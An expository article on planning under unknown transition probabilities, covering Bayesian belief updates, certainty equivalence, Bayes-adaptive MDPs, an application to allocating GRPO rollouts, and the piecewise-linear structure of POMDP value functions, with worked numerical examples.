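# Planning with Unknown Model Parameters: Belief-State Markov Decision Processes and Point-Based Approximation

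## Decisions when the environment's probabilities are unknown

Planning with unknown model parameters means choosing a good sequence of actions in an environment that responds at random, without knowing the probabilities of its responses. Control theorists began studying the problem in the 1950s, and today it belongs mostly to reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to act from the rewards they receive. An online shop faces this problem when it suggests products before it knows how visitors react, as does a physician who adjusts the dose of a drug while still learning how patients respond. Each decision brings an immediate reward and also produces data that may improve later decisions.

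In the Bayesian approach, the agent has a probability distribution over the environment's unknown probabilities and uses it to plan. This requires a few tools from statistics and from the theory of decisions under known probabilities.

### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities and rewards. When the agent takes action a in state s, it receives an expected reward R(s,a), and the process moves to state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the process reached that state. The model and its name go back to Richard Bellman's *A Markovian Decision Process* (1957). *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) uses an online shop as its running example. The state describes the customer and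 the shopping cart, the action is the advertisement on display, and the reward is the profit at checkout.

A policy is a rule that fixes which action to take in each state. To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the usual choice is the discounted return

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the factor two roles. With γ below one and bounded rewards, the sum stays finite even if the process never ends. Discounting also favours early rewards: at γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. One can read 1 − γ as the chance that the process stops at the next step. If the number of steps is fixed in advance, γ can equal one, since a finite sum needs no help to stay finite.

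The value function of a policy gives, for each state, the expected return of an agent that starts there and follows the policy. Write V(s) for the highest value that any policy can reach from s. This optimal value function satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

The best achievable return from s is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the states that action could lead to. An agent that knows V can act optimally by picking the action that attains the maximum in each state.

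The equation has V on both sides, so it does not hand over the answer directly. Value iteration gets there by repetition. Start with any guess V₀, put it into the right-hand side, call the result V₁, and carry on. Each such step is a backup. For γ below one, two lines show that the guesses converge:

|Vₖ₊₁(s) − V(s)| ≤ maxₐ γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) |Vₖ(s′) − V(s′)| ≤ γ maxₛ′ |Vₖ(s′) − V(s′)|

and therefore maxₛ |Vₖ(s) − V(s)| ≤ γᵏ maxₛ |V₀(s) − V(s)|, which goes to zero.

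The first inequality holds because the rewards cancel and because the maxima of two lists cannot differ by more than the largest gap between matching entries. The second holds because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. At γ = 0.9, 44 backups reduce the largest error to below 1% of its initial value. At γ = 1, the bound no longer guarantees that the error shrinks, but backups still solve problems with a fixed number of steps exactly. Starting from V₀ = 0, Vₖ is the highest expected total reward over k remaining steps, so two backups solve a two-step problem.

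All of this uses P(s′|s,a) in every backup. Without those numbers the agent cannot carry out even the first one.

### Learning a probability from counts

Let θ be the unknown transition probabilities. In the simplest case, θ is one number, the chance that a certain action succeeds. Before seeing any data, the agent has a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of θ. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data for each value of θ. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product to integrate to one, which gives the posterior. The posterior then serves as the prior for the next observation. The agent's belief b is its current distribution over θ.

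The Beta distribution is a convenient prior for the probability θ of an event that either happens or does not. Beta(α, β) has density proportional to θ^(α−1) (1−θ)^(β−1) and mean α/(α+β). Beta(1,1) is flat, so every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, and the mean is 1/2.

Now suppose the agent tries the action once and it succeeds. The calculation is short.

- The prior density is 1 for every θ.
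- The likelihood of one success is θ.
- The product is θ, whose integral from 0 to 1 is 1/2, so the posterior density is 2θ.
- That is the density of Beta(2,1), and its mean is the integral of θ · 2θ, which is 2/3.

A failure instead has likelihood 1 − θ and leads to Beta(1,2), with mean 1/3. In general, a success adds one to α and a failure adds one to β, so the agent can update its belief by counting, without computing any integrals. The mean is also the probability the agent should assign to success on the next try, because that probability is θ averaged over the belief.

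Two beliefs can have the same mean but change by different amounts in response to new data. The flat prior, Beta(1,1), has mean 1/2, as does Beta(2,2), the agent's belief after one success and one failure. Another success would raise the mean to 2/3 from the flat prior, to 3/5 from Beta(2,2), and only to about 0.505 from Beta(50,50). An agent that keeps the mean but discards the counts therefore can't tell how much it has left to learn.

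Most actions have more than two possible results. The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta distribution to these actions, with one count per possible next state. If the counts are φ₁, …, φₙ, the density is proportional to the product of the terms θᵢ^(φᵢ−1). Each observed transition to state i adds one to φᵢ. The predicted probability of state i is its count divided by the total. In the online shop, a customer who sees an advertisement may add a product to the cart, keep browsing, or check out. Starting from counts (1,1,1), each has a predicted probability of 1/3. If the customer keeps browsing, the counts become (1,2,1) and the predicted probabilities become 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

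A whole MDP needs one Dirichlet for each state-action pair. Duff and Barto (1996), in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, use an example with two states and two actions, where each action either keeps the process in its current state or moves it to the other. This gives four unknown probabilities, each with its own Beta distribution. With |S| states and |A| actions, the agent stores |S|²|A| counts, which is manageable. The usual assumption is that the pairs are independent, so observing a transition under one pair doesn't change the belief about any other. This keeps the arithmetic simple but can waste data. A shop that had watched a thousand customers respond to one advertisement would learn nothing from them about a very similar one.

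### Exploration, exploitation and certainty equivalence

An agent can learn from data by counting, but it must still decide which data to collect, and its interests in exploiting and exploring conflict. Duff and Barto illustrate this with an agent that has twenty flips to divide between two biased coins and wants to see as many heads as possible. The agent exploits by flipping the coin that currently looks better and explores by flipping the other, which will probably yield fewer heads but may turn out to be better. Finding out which coin is better is useful only to the extent that enough flips remain to benefit from knowing.

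Many practical methods use a rule of thumb to decide when to explore. Under the ε-greedy rule, for example, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best. The rule doesn't estimate how much the agent would learn from trying an action. Murphy notes that a constant ε is wasteful because the agent keeps trying every action at a fixed minimum rate, however much it already knows.

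Certainty equivalence ignores exploration. The agent replaces the unknown probabilities with their means under the current belief and solves the resulting MDP as if those means were the true probabilities. It then takes the first action of the solution, observes the transition, updates the counts and repeats the process. *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017) describes such a policy as one that "optimizes as if there is no estimation". The method is appealing because each step takes no more computation than solving an ordinary MDP of the original size.

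The shortcut loses nothing in one famous case. Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues recall in *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (2026) that for linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, an agent that cannot see the state exactly can put its best estimate in place of the true state and still act optimally. That result assumes that the dynamics are known and only the state is hidden. For more general systems, they show that if costs and dynamics vary smoothly with the state, the loss is small as long as the expected estimation error is small after every possible history. An agent that is still learning θ will have trouble meeting that condition, because the possible histories include those in which it never tried some action, and its error about that action is then as large as it was at the start. The paper also gives a case where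 the method is unsuitable. If the agent can pay a fee for a measurement that reveals the true state, a certainty-equivalent policy never pays it, however low the fee, because it treats the estimate as already exact.

Cozzolino, Gonzalez-Zubieta and Miller raised the same objection in the 1965 MIT technical report in which they proposed certainty equivalence for MDPs with uncertain transition probabilities. The procedure doesn't force the agent to try unexplored policies early on. If some very good policy looks bad under the prior, they wrote in a passage that Duff and Barto quote, "it is entirely possible that this heuristic will never provide the information needed" to recognise it. The agent avoids an action because its estimated value is low, so it doesn't collect the data that could correct the estimate.

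An agent that always chooses the option with the best record can permanently abandon a better one. Suppose it flips two coins once each, gets heads from coin A and tails from coin B, and from then on always flips the coin with the higher observed proportion of heads. A's proportion always stays above zero because it includes one head, so the agent never flips B again, even if B's probability of heads is 0.9. Beta priors reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. With uniform priors, the posterior means after the first two flips are 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B, and the agent returns to B only if A's mean drops to about 1/3. If A is a fair coin, there is a positive probability that this never happens.

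For a long time it was unclear how typical such cases are. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, give an exact answer for bandits, which are decision problems with a single state and several actions, or "arms", of unknown average reward. Their greedy agent fits the observed rewards by least squares and always picks the arm with the highest estimated average. It succeeds if, for every inferior arm, knowing that arm's average reward exactly would be enough to prove the arm inferior, given what the agent knows about the problem's structure. Success means that its total shortfall against the best arm grows only logarithmically with time. The condition holds, for example, when two arms have averages known to sum to 1, because learning that one average is 0.4 reveals that the other is 0.6. If the condition fails, there is a "decoy", an alternative model in which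 an inferior arm has the same average reward as in reality but is the best arm. Starting from one sample of each arm, the greedy agent then has a positive probability of settling on the inferior arm forever, and its expected shortfall grows in proportion to time.

The theorem covers finite sets of candidate models, with a partial extension to infinite ones, and the probability of getting stuck may be very small. Slivkins and colleagues also note that large experiments have had mixed results, with greedy choice performing well in some settings. Where the situation varies enough from one decision to the next, as it does with a stream of different customers, an agent can learn about every action without deliberately exploring. So certainty equivalence will not necessarily fail in a given application, but if it fails in the way described in 1965, more data of the same kind will not fix it.

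Keskin and Zeevi prove a similar result for a continuous choice, such as a price or a dose, where the response depends on one unknown parameter. With positive probability, the agent's estimates converge to a wrong value at which its choices no longer provide information about the parameter. They also find that the agent can avoid this either by experimenting deliberately or by basing its estimates on a suitably chosen window of recent data.

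Planning a few steps ahead is not always enough either. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) studies a sequence of agents who share all past data and hold Beta beliefs about two arms. Each agent makes a short run of decisions and plans them optimally, including any exploration. Yet for every fixed run length, there is a positive probability that the agents collectively abandon the better arm after a limited number of trials, because no agent gives up reward in its own run for information that would help only later agents. How much exploration is worthwhile to an agent depends on how long it can use the results.

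For the same reason, an agent that stops learning has not necessarily made a mistake. Keskin and Zeevi cite a 1974 result by the economist Michael Rothschild that, in a bandit problem with discounting, even the policy that is optimal under the agent's prior may, with positive probability, never identify the best arm. Past some point, another trial gives up more immediate reward than the discounted benefit expected from it. A theory should therefore provide a way to measure the value of information and compare it with immediate reward.

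### A safe action and a risky action

A small problem shows how such a loss arises. The agent chooses twice between the same two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 0.55 for certain. The risky action gives a reward of 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise. The agent does not know θ and starts from the flat prior Beta(1,1). It sees the result of its first choice before making the second. There is no discounting, so the agent aims to maximize the expected total reward over the two steps.

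To write this as an MDP, let the risky action lead to a state "win" with probability θ and to a state "loss" with probability 1 − θ. Arriving in "win" gives a reward of 1, and both actions are available in every state. Then θ is an unknown transition probability.

The safe action gives a reward of 0.55 whatever θ is, so an agent that takes it learns nothing about θ. In the terms of Slivkins and colleagues, a world with θ = 0.3 is a decoy for a world with θ = 0.9, because the safe action gives the same reward in both but is the right choice only when θ = 0.3. The risky action has an expected reward of 1/2 under the prior, slightly below 0.55. One trial would raise that expectation to 2/3 or lower it to 1/3, with one step left to use the result. The agent has to decide whether this information is worth the lower expected reward on the first step.

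## Making the belief part of the state, 1959 to 2002

The two-step problem becomes an ordinary planning problem if the agent treats its own belief as part of the state. A win would change its belief to Beta(2,1) and a loss would change it to Beta(1,2), and the agent knows the probability of each before acting. In *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes*, Bellman and Kalaba (1959) turned this idea into a general method. They worked at the RAND Corporation and wanted a mathematical foundation for control devices that improve with experience.

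Bellman and Kalaba studied what they called "second-level processes", in which the results of decisions follow a fixed distribution that the controller doesn't know. They defined the state of such a process as the physical state paired with an "information pattern", which is the controller's current estimate of the distribution. The controller treats this estimate as the true distribution until it learns more, and then revises it by a known rule.

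In this form the method is hard to use, because the value function takes an entire distribution as its argument. Bellman and Kalaba avoided this problem by using families of distributions that can be described by a few numbers. In their example, a controller tries to keep a quantity u close to zero. At each stage the new value of u is a·u + v + r, where a is a known constant, v is an adjustment that the controller chooses within limits, and r is a disturbance that equals 1 with unknown probability p and 0 otherwise. After m ones and n zeros, the controller's belief about p depends only on the prior and these two counts. The state is therefore three numbers, (u, m, n), and each stage updates u and adds one to either m or n.

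### From dual control to reinforcement learning

Control theorists in the Soviet Union were working on the same problem. The name "dual control" comes from Feldbaum's *Dual control theory. I* (1960). It refers to the two effects of a control signal, which steers the system and reveals how it responds. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues trace Bayesian reinforcement learning with an explicit model back to this literature.

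Silver (1963), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*, applied Bayesian methods to Markov processes with several states. In one version, the agent has a list of possible transition matrices and a probability for each. In Silver's example, one of two mice that look alike is in a pair of connected cages. In each period, mouse 1 stays in cage 1 with probability 0.1 and mouse 2 with probability 0.5. If an observer starts with a probability of 0.8 that the mouse is mouse 1 and then sees it stay in cage 1 once, Bayes' rule lowers that probability to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.10), or about 0.44.

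Silver then let the observer watch more transitions, at a cost, before naming a mouse. Naming mouse 1 wrongly costs 5, naming mouse 2 wrongly costs 16, and watching one more transition costs at most 1. Suppose the mouse is in cage 1, the observer gives mouse 1 a probability of 0.3, and the observer can watch at most three more transitions. Naming a mouse immediately has an expected cost of at least 3.50, while watching another transition first reduces the expected cost to about 3. Silver calculated the cost over pairs of cage and belief and proved that it is piecewise linear in the belief, a property central to later exact methods. However, the observer can't influence the mouse and only decides when to stop watching. Silver called the analysis of the fuller problem, in which the agent's actions also affect the transitions, "quite formidable".

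In the other version, Silver put a Dirichlet prior, which he called a multidimensional Beta distribution, on each row of the transition matrix. Martin continued the Bayesian treatment in *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains* (1967), which began as an MIT thesis. According to van Hee (1978), Martin applied value iteration to the enlarged problem and found that even examples with two states and two actions took a great deal of computing. Van Hee also reports that Bellman and several later writers had stated that the enlarged problem was equivalent to the original one, but that Hinderer gave the first systematic proof in 1970, for countable sets of states and actions. Rieder soon extended the proof to more general spaces.

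The idea entered reinforcement learning through Michael Duff. In 1996, Duff and Barto credited Bellman and Kalaba with resolving the conflict between exploration and exploitation in principle, and called the physical state and information together a "hyperstate". In the doctoral thesis *Optimal learning* (2002), Duff gave the enlarged problem its present name, the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP). Duff kept the full Bayesian model and approximated its solution with two tools from reinforcement learning: simulation, and value functions or policies with a limited number of adjustable parameters.

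### Building the enlarged problem

P(s′|s,a,θ) denotes the transition probabilities of the original MDP when the unknown parameters have the value θ. A hyperstate is a pair (s,b), where s is the physical state and b is the agent's belief about θ. The actions are the same as in the original MDP. We still need to find the probability of moving from one hyperstate to another.

Suppose the agent takes action a in hyperstate (s,b). It doesn't know θ, so it averages the transition probability over its belief:

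P(s′|s,b,a) = ∫ b(θ) P(s′|s,a,θ) dθ

This is the predictive probability of s′. When the agent sees which state it has reached, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(θ) = b(θ) P(s′|s,a,θ) / P(s′|s,b,a)

The denominator is again the predictive probability, which makes b′ integrate to one. In this second step, b, a, s and s′ determine b′ uniquely, so all the uncertainty about the next hyperstate lies in s′. An action can therefore lead from each hyperstate to at most as many new hyperstates as there are physical states. With Dirichlet priors, both formulas reduce to counting, as in the online shop.

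The Bellman equation for hyperstates is

V(s,b) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,b,a) [ R(s,a,s′) + γ V(s′,b′) ]

Here R(s,a,s′) is the known reward for a transition from s to s′ under action a. The reward is inside the sum over s′ because its expected value depends on the unknown transition probabilities. A policy that chooses a maximizing action in every hyperstate is Bayes-optimal.

θ appears nowhere in this equation, since the integral has averaged it out. The agent therefore faces an MDP whose transition probabilities it knows completely, and every method for solving MDPs applies in principle. The equation also contains no separate bonus for exploration. If an action is informative, its benefit appears in V(s′,b′), because a better-informed agent can choose better actions later.

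That benefit disappears if b replaces b′ on the right-hand side. The belief then stays fixed throughout the calculation, and the equation becomes the ordinary Bellman equation for an MDP with transition probabilities P(s′|s,b,a). For Dirichlet beliefs these are the posterior means, so the result is certainty equivalence.

### Why the belief can replace the history

A policy that uses only the current hyperstate can perform as well as one that uses everything that has happened so far.

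Consider a history of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₜ. For a given θ, its probability is the product of the transition probabilities along the way and the probabilities with which the agent chose its actions. The agent never sees θ and chooses on the basis of the history alone, so the second group of factors is the same for every θ. These factors cancel when Bayes' rule rescales the posterior, which leaves

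bₜ(θ) ∝ b₀(θ) · P(s₁|s₀,a₀,θ) · … · P(sₜ|sₜ₋₁,aₜ₋₁,θ)

The agent's reasons for choosing its actions thus do not affect what it should conclude from their results. The order of the transitions does not matter either, because reordering the factors leaves the product unchanged.

If two histories end in the same physical state and the same belief, any action gives the same rewards and the same probabilities for the next state after both, and any given next state produces the same new belief. With one step left, the best action is therefore the same after both histories. With two steps left, the immediate rewards and the values of what follows are the same, so the best action is again the same. The same reasoning extends to any finite number of steps. With discounting and bounded rewards, it also extends to an unlimited number, because rewards in the distant future contribute almost nothing.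 A policy that uses only hyperstates can thus match the best policy that uses the full history. The physical state and the belief together are therefore a sufficient statistic for the history.

The two descriptions also assign the same probability to every sequence of events. With a flat prior, two wins in a row have probability ∫ θ² dθ = 1/3 in the original problem. In the enlarged problem, the first win has probability 1/2 and a second win after that has probability 2/3, so the product is also 1/3.

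We can also see the equivalence by treating θ as a fixed part of the state that the agent cannot observe. The problem is then a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which some of the state is hidden. Beliefs are sufficient statistics in POMDPs as well. In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) use this property when they give a language model only the current belief about the hidden state, without the log of past actions and observations.

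### Solving the two-step problem

In the problem with a safe reward of 0.55 and a risky reward of 1 with probability θ, the physical state does not affect what the agent can do or earn next, so the agent can plan using only its belief about θ. The solution starts at the last step and works backward.

With one step left, information has no further use, so the agent takes the action with the higher expected reward.

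- After a win, the belief is Beta(2,1). The risky action has an expected reward of 2/3, so the agent takes it.
- After a loss, the belief is Beta(1,2). The risky action has an expected reward of only 1/3, so the agent takes the safe action and earns 0.55.
- After a safe first step, the belief is still Beta(1,1). The risky action has an expected reward of 1/2, so the agent again takes the safe action.

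With two steps left, starting with the safe action gives 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10. Starting with the risky action gives

0.5 + 0.5 · (2/3) + 0.5 · 0.55 ≈ 1.108

The Bayes-optimal policy therefore starts with the risky action. This lowers the expected reward on the first step by 0.05 but raises it on the second by 0.058, from 0.55 to about 0.608. If the calculation used the old belief instead of the updated one, starting with the risky action would be worth 0.5 + 0.55 = 1.05, and the agent would choose the safe action twice.

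The trial helps because the agent can respond differently to the two results. If it had to take the same second action after a win as after a loss, the information would not increase its expected reward, because the average of the two possible posterior means before the trial is (2/3 + 1/3)/2 = 1/2, the same as the prior mean.

Exploring is only slightly better here. If the safe reward were above 5/9 (about 0.556), the agent would do better to take the safe action twice. Adding a third step increases the advantage of exploring. With a safe reward of 0.55, starting with the risky action then gives an expected total reward of 1.725, compared with 1.65 for always taking the safe action, and exploring remains worthwhile up to a safe reward of 13/22 (about 0.591).

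### What "optimal" means

The figure of 1.108 is an average over the prior. For a particular θ, the policy of trying the risky action and repeating it only after a win earns

θ + θ · θ + (1 − θ) · 0.55

The table compares it with two policies that ignore the result of the first step.

| Policy | θ = 0.2 | θ = 0.55 | θ = 0.9 | Average under the flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
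| Always risky | 0.40 | 1.10 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| Risky, then repeat only after a win | 0.68 | 1.10 | 1.765 | 1.108 |

Always playing safe does better than the Bayes-optimal policy when θ is below 0.55, and always taking the risk does better when θ is between 0.55 and 1. The Bayes-optimal policy still has the highest average because the agent doesn't know which case it is in, and this policy does tolerably well in both. An agent that knew θ from the start would earn 1.3025 on average, about 0.19 more than the best possible planning can earn without knowing θ.

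van Hee observes that, except in trivial cases, no policy is the best for every value of the parameter. Some criterion must therefore weigh the values against each other. Van Hee reads the prior as a weight function that expresses how important the decision maker considers each value. On this reading the prior need not describe how nature picked θ, and Bayes-optimality says only that no policy has a higher weighted average.

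### Wrong priors

One objection is that the prior may be wrong. In the two-step problem, even a modest change to the prior reverses the decision. If the agent starts from Beta(2,2), the mean is still 1/2 but rises only to 3/5 after a win. Starting with the risky action then earns an expected 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.6 + 0.5 · 0.55 = 1.075, less than the 1.10 from playing safe. If θ is actually 0.9, this agent earns 1.10, while the agent with the flat prior would average 1.765. If θ is 0.2, the agent with the flat prior does worse on average.

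Collecting more data is a less reliable remedy for a poor prior here than statisticians often suggest, because the prior also influences which data the agent collects. The agent with Beta(2,2), for example, plays safe and learns nothing about θ. A prior that gives zero probability to the true θ and the values around it is worse still, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so the probability of those values stays zero whatever the agent observes.

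A better reply is to put real knowledge into the prior. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues point out that an online shop usually starts with some. For example, a customer who has put one brand in the cart will probably like other products of that brand, and a prior can express this. A prior with some weight also stops the agent from drawing strong conclusions from its first few observations.

Silver gave a simple procedure for turning an expert's estimates into Dirichlet counts. The expert states a mean and a variance for each transition probability. The counts match the means exactly, and their total gives the best overall fit to the variances. In Silver's example, four outcomes have means of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and variances of 0.004, 0.008, 0.001 and 0.004. The total comes to 47 and the counts to 5, 9, 14 and 19. The fit can be poor because a Dirichlet distribution has only one number, the total,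 to express confidence in all its probabilities. Here the third probability gets a variance of about 0.0044, more than four times what the expert stated. Silver looked for a more flexible distribution that was equally easy to update and did not find one.

### Planning for the worst case

In addition to the Bayesian criterion, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* (Satia and Lave, 1973) considers two criteria that don't require a prior. Under the max-min criterion, the agent specifies which transition probabilities are possible and chooses the policy with the best return in the worst case, while under the max-max criterion it chooses the policy with the best return in the most favourable case. For each of these two criteria, the paper gives a version of policy iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly evaluates and improves a policy.

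If every θ between 0 and 1 is possible, the max-min agent in the two-step problem always plays safe. Any use of the risky action would lower its return if θ were 0, however unlikely that is, so the agent gains nothing from the chance to learn. The criterion also requires judgement about which values are possible. If the agent can rule out every θ below 0.6, the max-min choice is to take the risky action twice. Van Hee rejected the criterion, citing an example in which it had "odd implications". Still, when a bad outcome is catastrophic and nobody can defend a particular prior, a guaranteed minimum may be preferable to a higher average.

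Satia and Lave also used the two extreme criteria to help solve the Bayesian problem. A policy that earns at least a given amount for every possible θ also earns at least that amount on average, so the max-min return is a lower bound on the Bayes-optimal return. The max-max return is an upper bound because no policy can earn more than that for any possible θ. In the two-step problem, the bounds are 1.10 and 2, and the Bayes-optimal return is 1.108. An algorithm can use such bounds to discard groups of policies without evaluating each one.

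### Drifting parameters

The construction assumes that θ never changes. Silver made this explicit by comparing nature to an opponent who chooses a transition matrix at the start and cannot change it later. Satia and Lave also assumed stationary processes.

When θ drifts, large counts no longer mean that the agent knows its current value. After a thousand observations the agent's belief is narrow, so new data barely move it. If θ has changed in the meantime, the belief will be concentrated on an outdated value, and the Bellman equation will undervalue trying neglected actions again. An informative prior doesn't help, because the error is in the likelihood, which assumes that θ is fixed. If the agent knows how θ tends to drift, it can treat θ as a hidden state that changes over time, but updating the belief is then harder than adding one to a count. A simpler remedy is to plan over periods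 short enough for θ to stay roughly constant and start each period with a fresh belief.

### Allocating training attempts with Beta counts

Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues (2026) use this remedy in *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training*. GRPO trains language models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question several times, and training reinforces the attempts that scored better than the average for that question. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a question contributes nothing to training when all attempts succeed or all fail. Standard GRPO still gives every question the same number of attempts, or "rollouts".

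Moradi Kalarde and colleagues treat the allocation of attempts among questions as a BAMDP. The unknown parameters are the model's success probabilities on the B questions in a batch, each with its own Beta belief. Each action chooses which question gets the next attempt, and the result adds one to a count for that question. The counts record everything relevant, so they form the entire state. The reward comes only after all N attempts. In the main experiments, it is the smallest variance of results on any question, which encourages a mix of successes and failures on every question. Value iteration solves the problem once before training and produces a table that gives the next question for each combination of counts.

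Training changes the model's success probabilities, so the beliefs are reset to Beta(1,1) for each new batch. The reset handles drift between batches, but the flat prior ignores available information. Before training, one of the models needed at least eight attempts on more than 28% of the questions from MATH, a set of competition problems. Under a flat prior, the probability of seven failures in a row is only 1/8, or 12.5%.

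The researchers tested the method with four small language models, four sets of reasoning questions and three variants of GRPO, keeping the total number of attempts the same. Adaptive allocation gave higher final accuracy than equal allocation in all 42 comparisons, which is good evidence that it works better. With the standard variant, the gains ranged from 0.15 percentage points, for a small mathematical model on school-level word problems, to 11 points, for Gemma 3 on commonsense questions. The researchers did not test a simple adaptive rule, such as giving more attempts to questions without mixed results, so it is unclear how much of the gain requires Bayes-optimal planning.

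Computing the table takes on the order of B·N²ᴮ operations. This is polynomial in the number of attempts if the number of questions is fixed, but it grows exponentially with the number of questions. Four questions and 16 attempts allow 735,471 combinations of counts, while eight questions and 32 attempts allow more than two trillion.

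## Exact solutions and why they grow so fast, 1963 to 2000

The table for allocating training attempts covers only the beliefs that can arise from one fixed prior. Another family of exact methods finds the best action for every possible belief. These methods come from research on hidden states, but they also work for unknown parameters, because an unknown parameter is a hidden state that never changes.

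### Partially observable MDPs

A POMDP consists of an MDP, a set of observations, and the probability O(o|s′,a) of observation o when action a has led to state s′. The agent sees the observation but not the state. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Spaan, 2012) gives the example of a robot in a circular corridor with 26 positions and three identical doors. Its sensor correctly distinguishes door from corridor nine times out of ten, and a command to go forward moves it three, four or five positions. After one reading of "door", the robot is fairly sure that it is at a door but can't tell which one. If it moves forward and reads "door" again, it can use the spacing of the doors to narrow down its position.

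After action a and observation o, the robot's new belief is

b′(s′) ∝ O(o|s′,a) Σₛ P(s′|s,a) b(s)

The sum accounts for the movement, and the factor in front of it accounts for the observation. A move can make the belief less certain, since the robot doesn't know exactly how far it moved.

A BAMDP can be written as a POMDP whose hidden state is the pair (s,θ). The agent observes s exactly but never observes θ. Each transition moves s to s′ with probability P(s′|s,a,θ) and leaves θ unchanged, so the sum over old values of θ has only one term and the belief update reduces to the BAMDP update. Unlike the robot's position, θ is fixed, so the agent doesn't become less certain of it between observations. If θ has m possible values, the result is an ordinary finite POMDP with m|S| hidden states and |S| observations.

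### The value of a fixed plan

A conditional plan specifies a first action, a second action for each observation that could follow, and so on up to the horizon. It forms a tree with an action at each node and a branch for each observation. Littman (1996) calls it a policy tree in *Algorithms for Sequential Decision Making*.

Let α(θ) be the expected return of one such plan when the parameters are θ. This number does not depend on the agent's belief, because the plan already fixes what to do after every outcome. An agent with belief b therefore expects the plan to earn

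V(b) = Σ b(θ) α(θ), summed over θ

This is a linear function of b. The list of numbers α(θ), one for each possible θ, is the plan's α-vector. If θ is continuous, the sum becomes an integral and α is called an α-function. For example, the plan "risky, then repeat only after a win" has the α-function θ + θ² + 0.55(1 − θ). Its graph against θ is curved, but the plan's value is still linear in the belief. Averaging the α-function over the flat prior gives 1.108, as before.

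With a finite horizon and finitely many actions and observations, there are finitely many plans. The optimal value at b is the highest value that any of them has there:

V*(b) = max over plans of Σ b(θ) α(θ)

The maximum of finitely many linear functions is piecewise linear and convex. Convexity means that information cannot lower the agent's expected value. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two beliefs the agent should hold. An agent that sees the coin can choose the best plan for each belief, while an agent that does not see it has to choose one plan for the average of the two. The first agent can always use that same plan for both beliefs, so on average it does at least as well.

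### Two candidate models

In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a safe reward of 0.55 and a risky reward of 1 with probability θ. If the agent knows that θ is either 0.2 or 0.8, its belief is a single number p, the probability that θ = 0.8. Each two-step plan has an α-vector with two entries, and the plan's value is (1 − p) times the first entry plus p times the second.

| Plan | θ = 0.2 | θ = 0.8 | Value at p = 0.5 | Best when |
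|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, then safe | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | p is below 0.483 |
| Safe, then risky | 0.75 | 1.35 | 1.05 | never |
| Risky, then risky | 0.40 | 1.60 | 1.00 | p is above 0.848 |
| Risky, then repeat only after a win | 0.68 | 1.55 | 1.115 | p is between 0.483 and 0.848 |
| Risky, then repeat only after a loss | 0.47 | 1.40 | 0.935 | never |

The graph of the optimal value against p has three straight pieces. It is flat up to p = 0.483, then rises with slope 0.87 up to p = 0.848, and with slope 1.20 after that. At p = 0.5 the best plan earns 1.115. If the agent knew θ before it started, it would earn 1.10 or 1.60 with equal probability, for an average of 1.35.

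With one step left, the agent should take the risky action only if p exceeds 7/12, or about 0.583. With two steps left, it should start with the risky action if p exceeds 0.483, so it explores when p is between 0.483 and 0.583.

### The proofs of 1963 and 1973

Value iteration builds the value function for k+1 steps from the one for k steps, without listing whole plans. Each step updates the belief with Bayes' rule, which divides by the predictive probability. The new belief is therefore a nonlinear function of the old one, so it is not obvious that the value function remains piecewise linear.

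Silver encountered the difficulty in the mouse example. When he calculated the expected cost of watching one more transition, the terms in the denominators cancelled. "Fortunately this always occurs", he wrote, and he proved it by induction in an appendix. If the observer has to name a mouse immediately, the expected cost is the smaller of two linear functions of the belief. Now suppose that the cost with fewer observations left is piecewise linear, so that on any one piece it has the form Σ c(θ) b′(θ), where b′ is the belief after the next transition. The expected cost weights this by the predictive probability of the transition, which is exactly the denominator in b′:

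P(s′|s,b) · Σ c(θ) b′(θ) = Σ c(θ) P(s′|s,θ) b(θ)

The right-hand side is linear in the old belief b. Summing over the possible transitions and taking the minimum over the two actions, stopping and watching, keeps the function piecewise linear.

Silver's proof covers any finite list of known transition matrices, but only for the problem of choosing whether to stop or keep watching. The problem minimizes cost, so its value function is a minimum of linear functions and is concave, unlike the convex value function for maximizing reward.

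The general theorem comes from Smallwood and Sondik's *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973). They studied a controller that acts on a finite-state process and sees only outputs that depend probabilistically on the state. They proved that with finitely many decisions left, the optimal payoff is a piecewise linear and convex function of the state probabilities. They also outlined an algorithm based on this property and applied it to machine maintenance. *A corrected and improved computational scheme* (1991) fixed an error in the algorithm, but the theorem did not need correcting.

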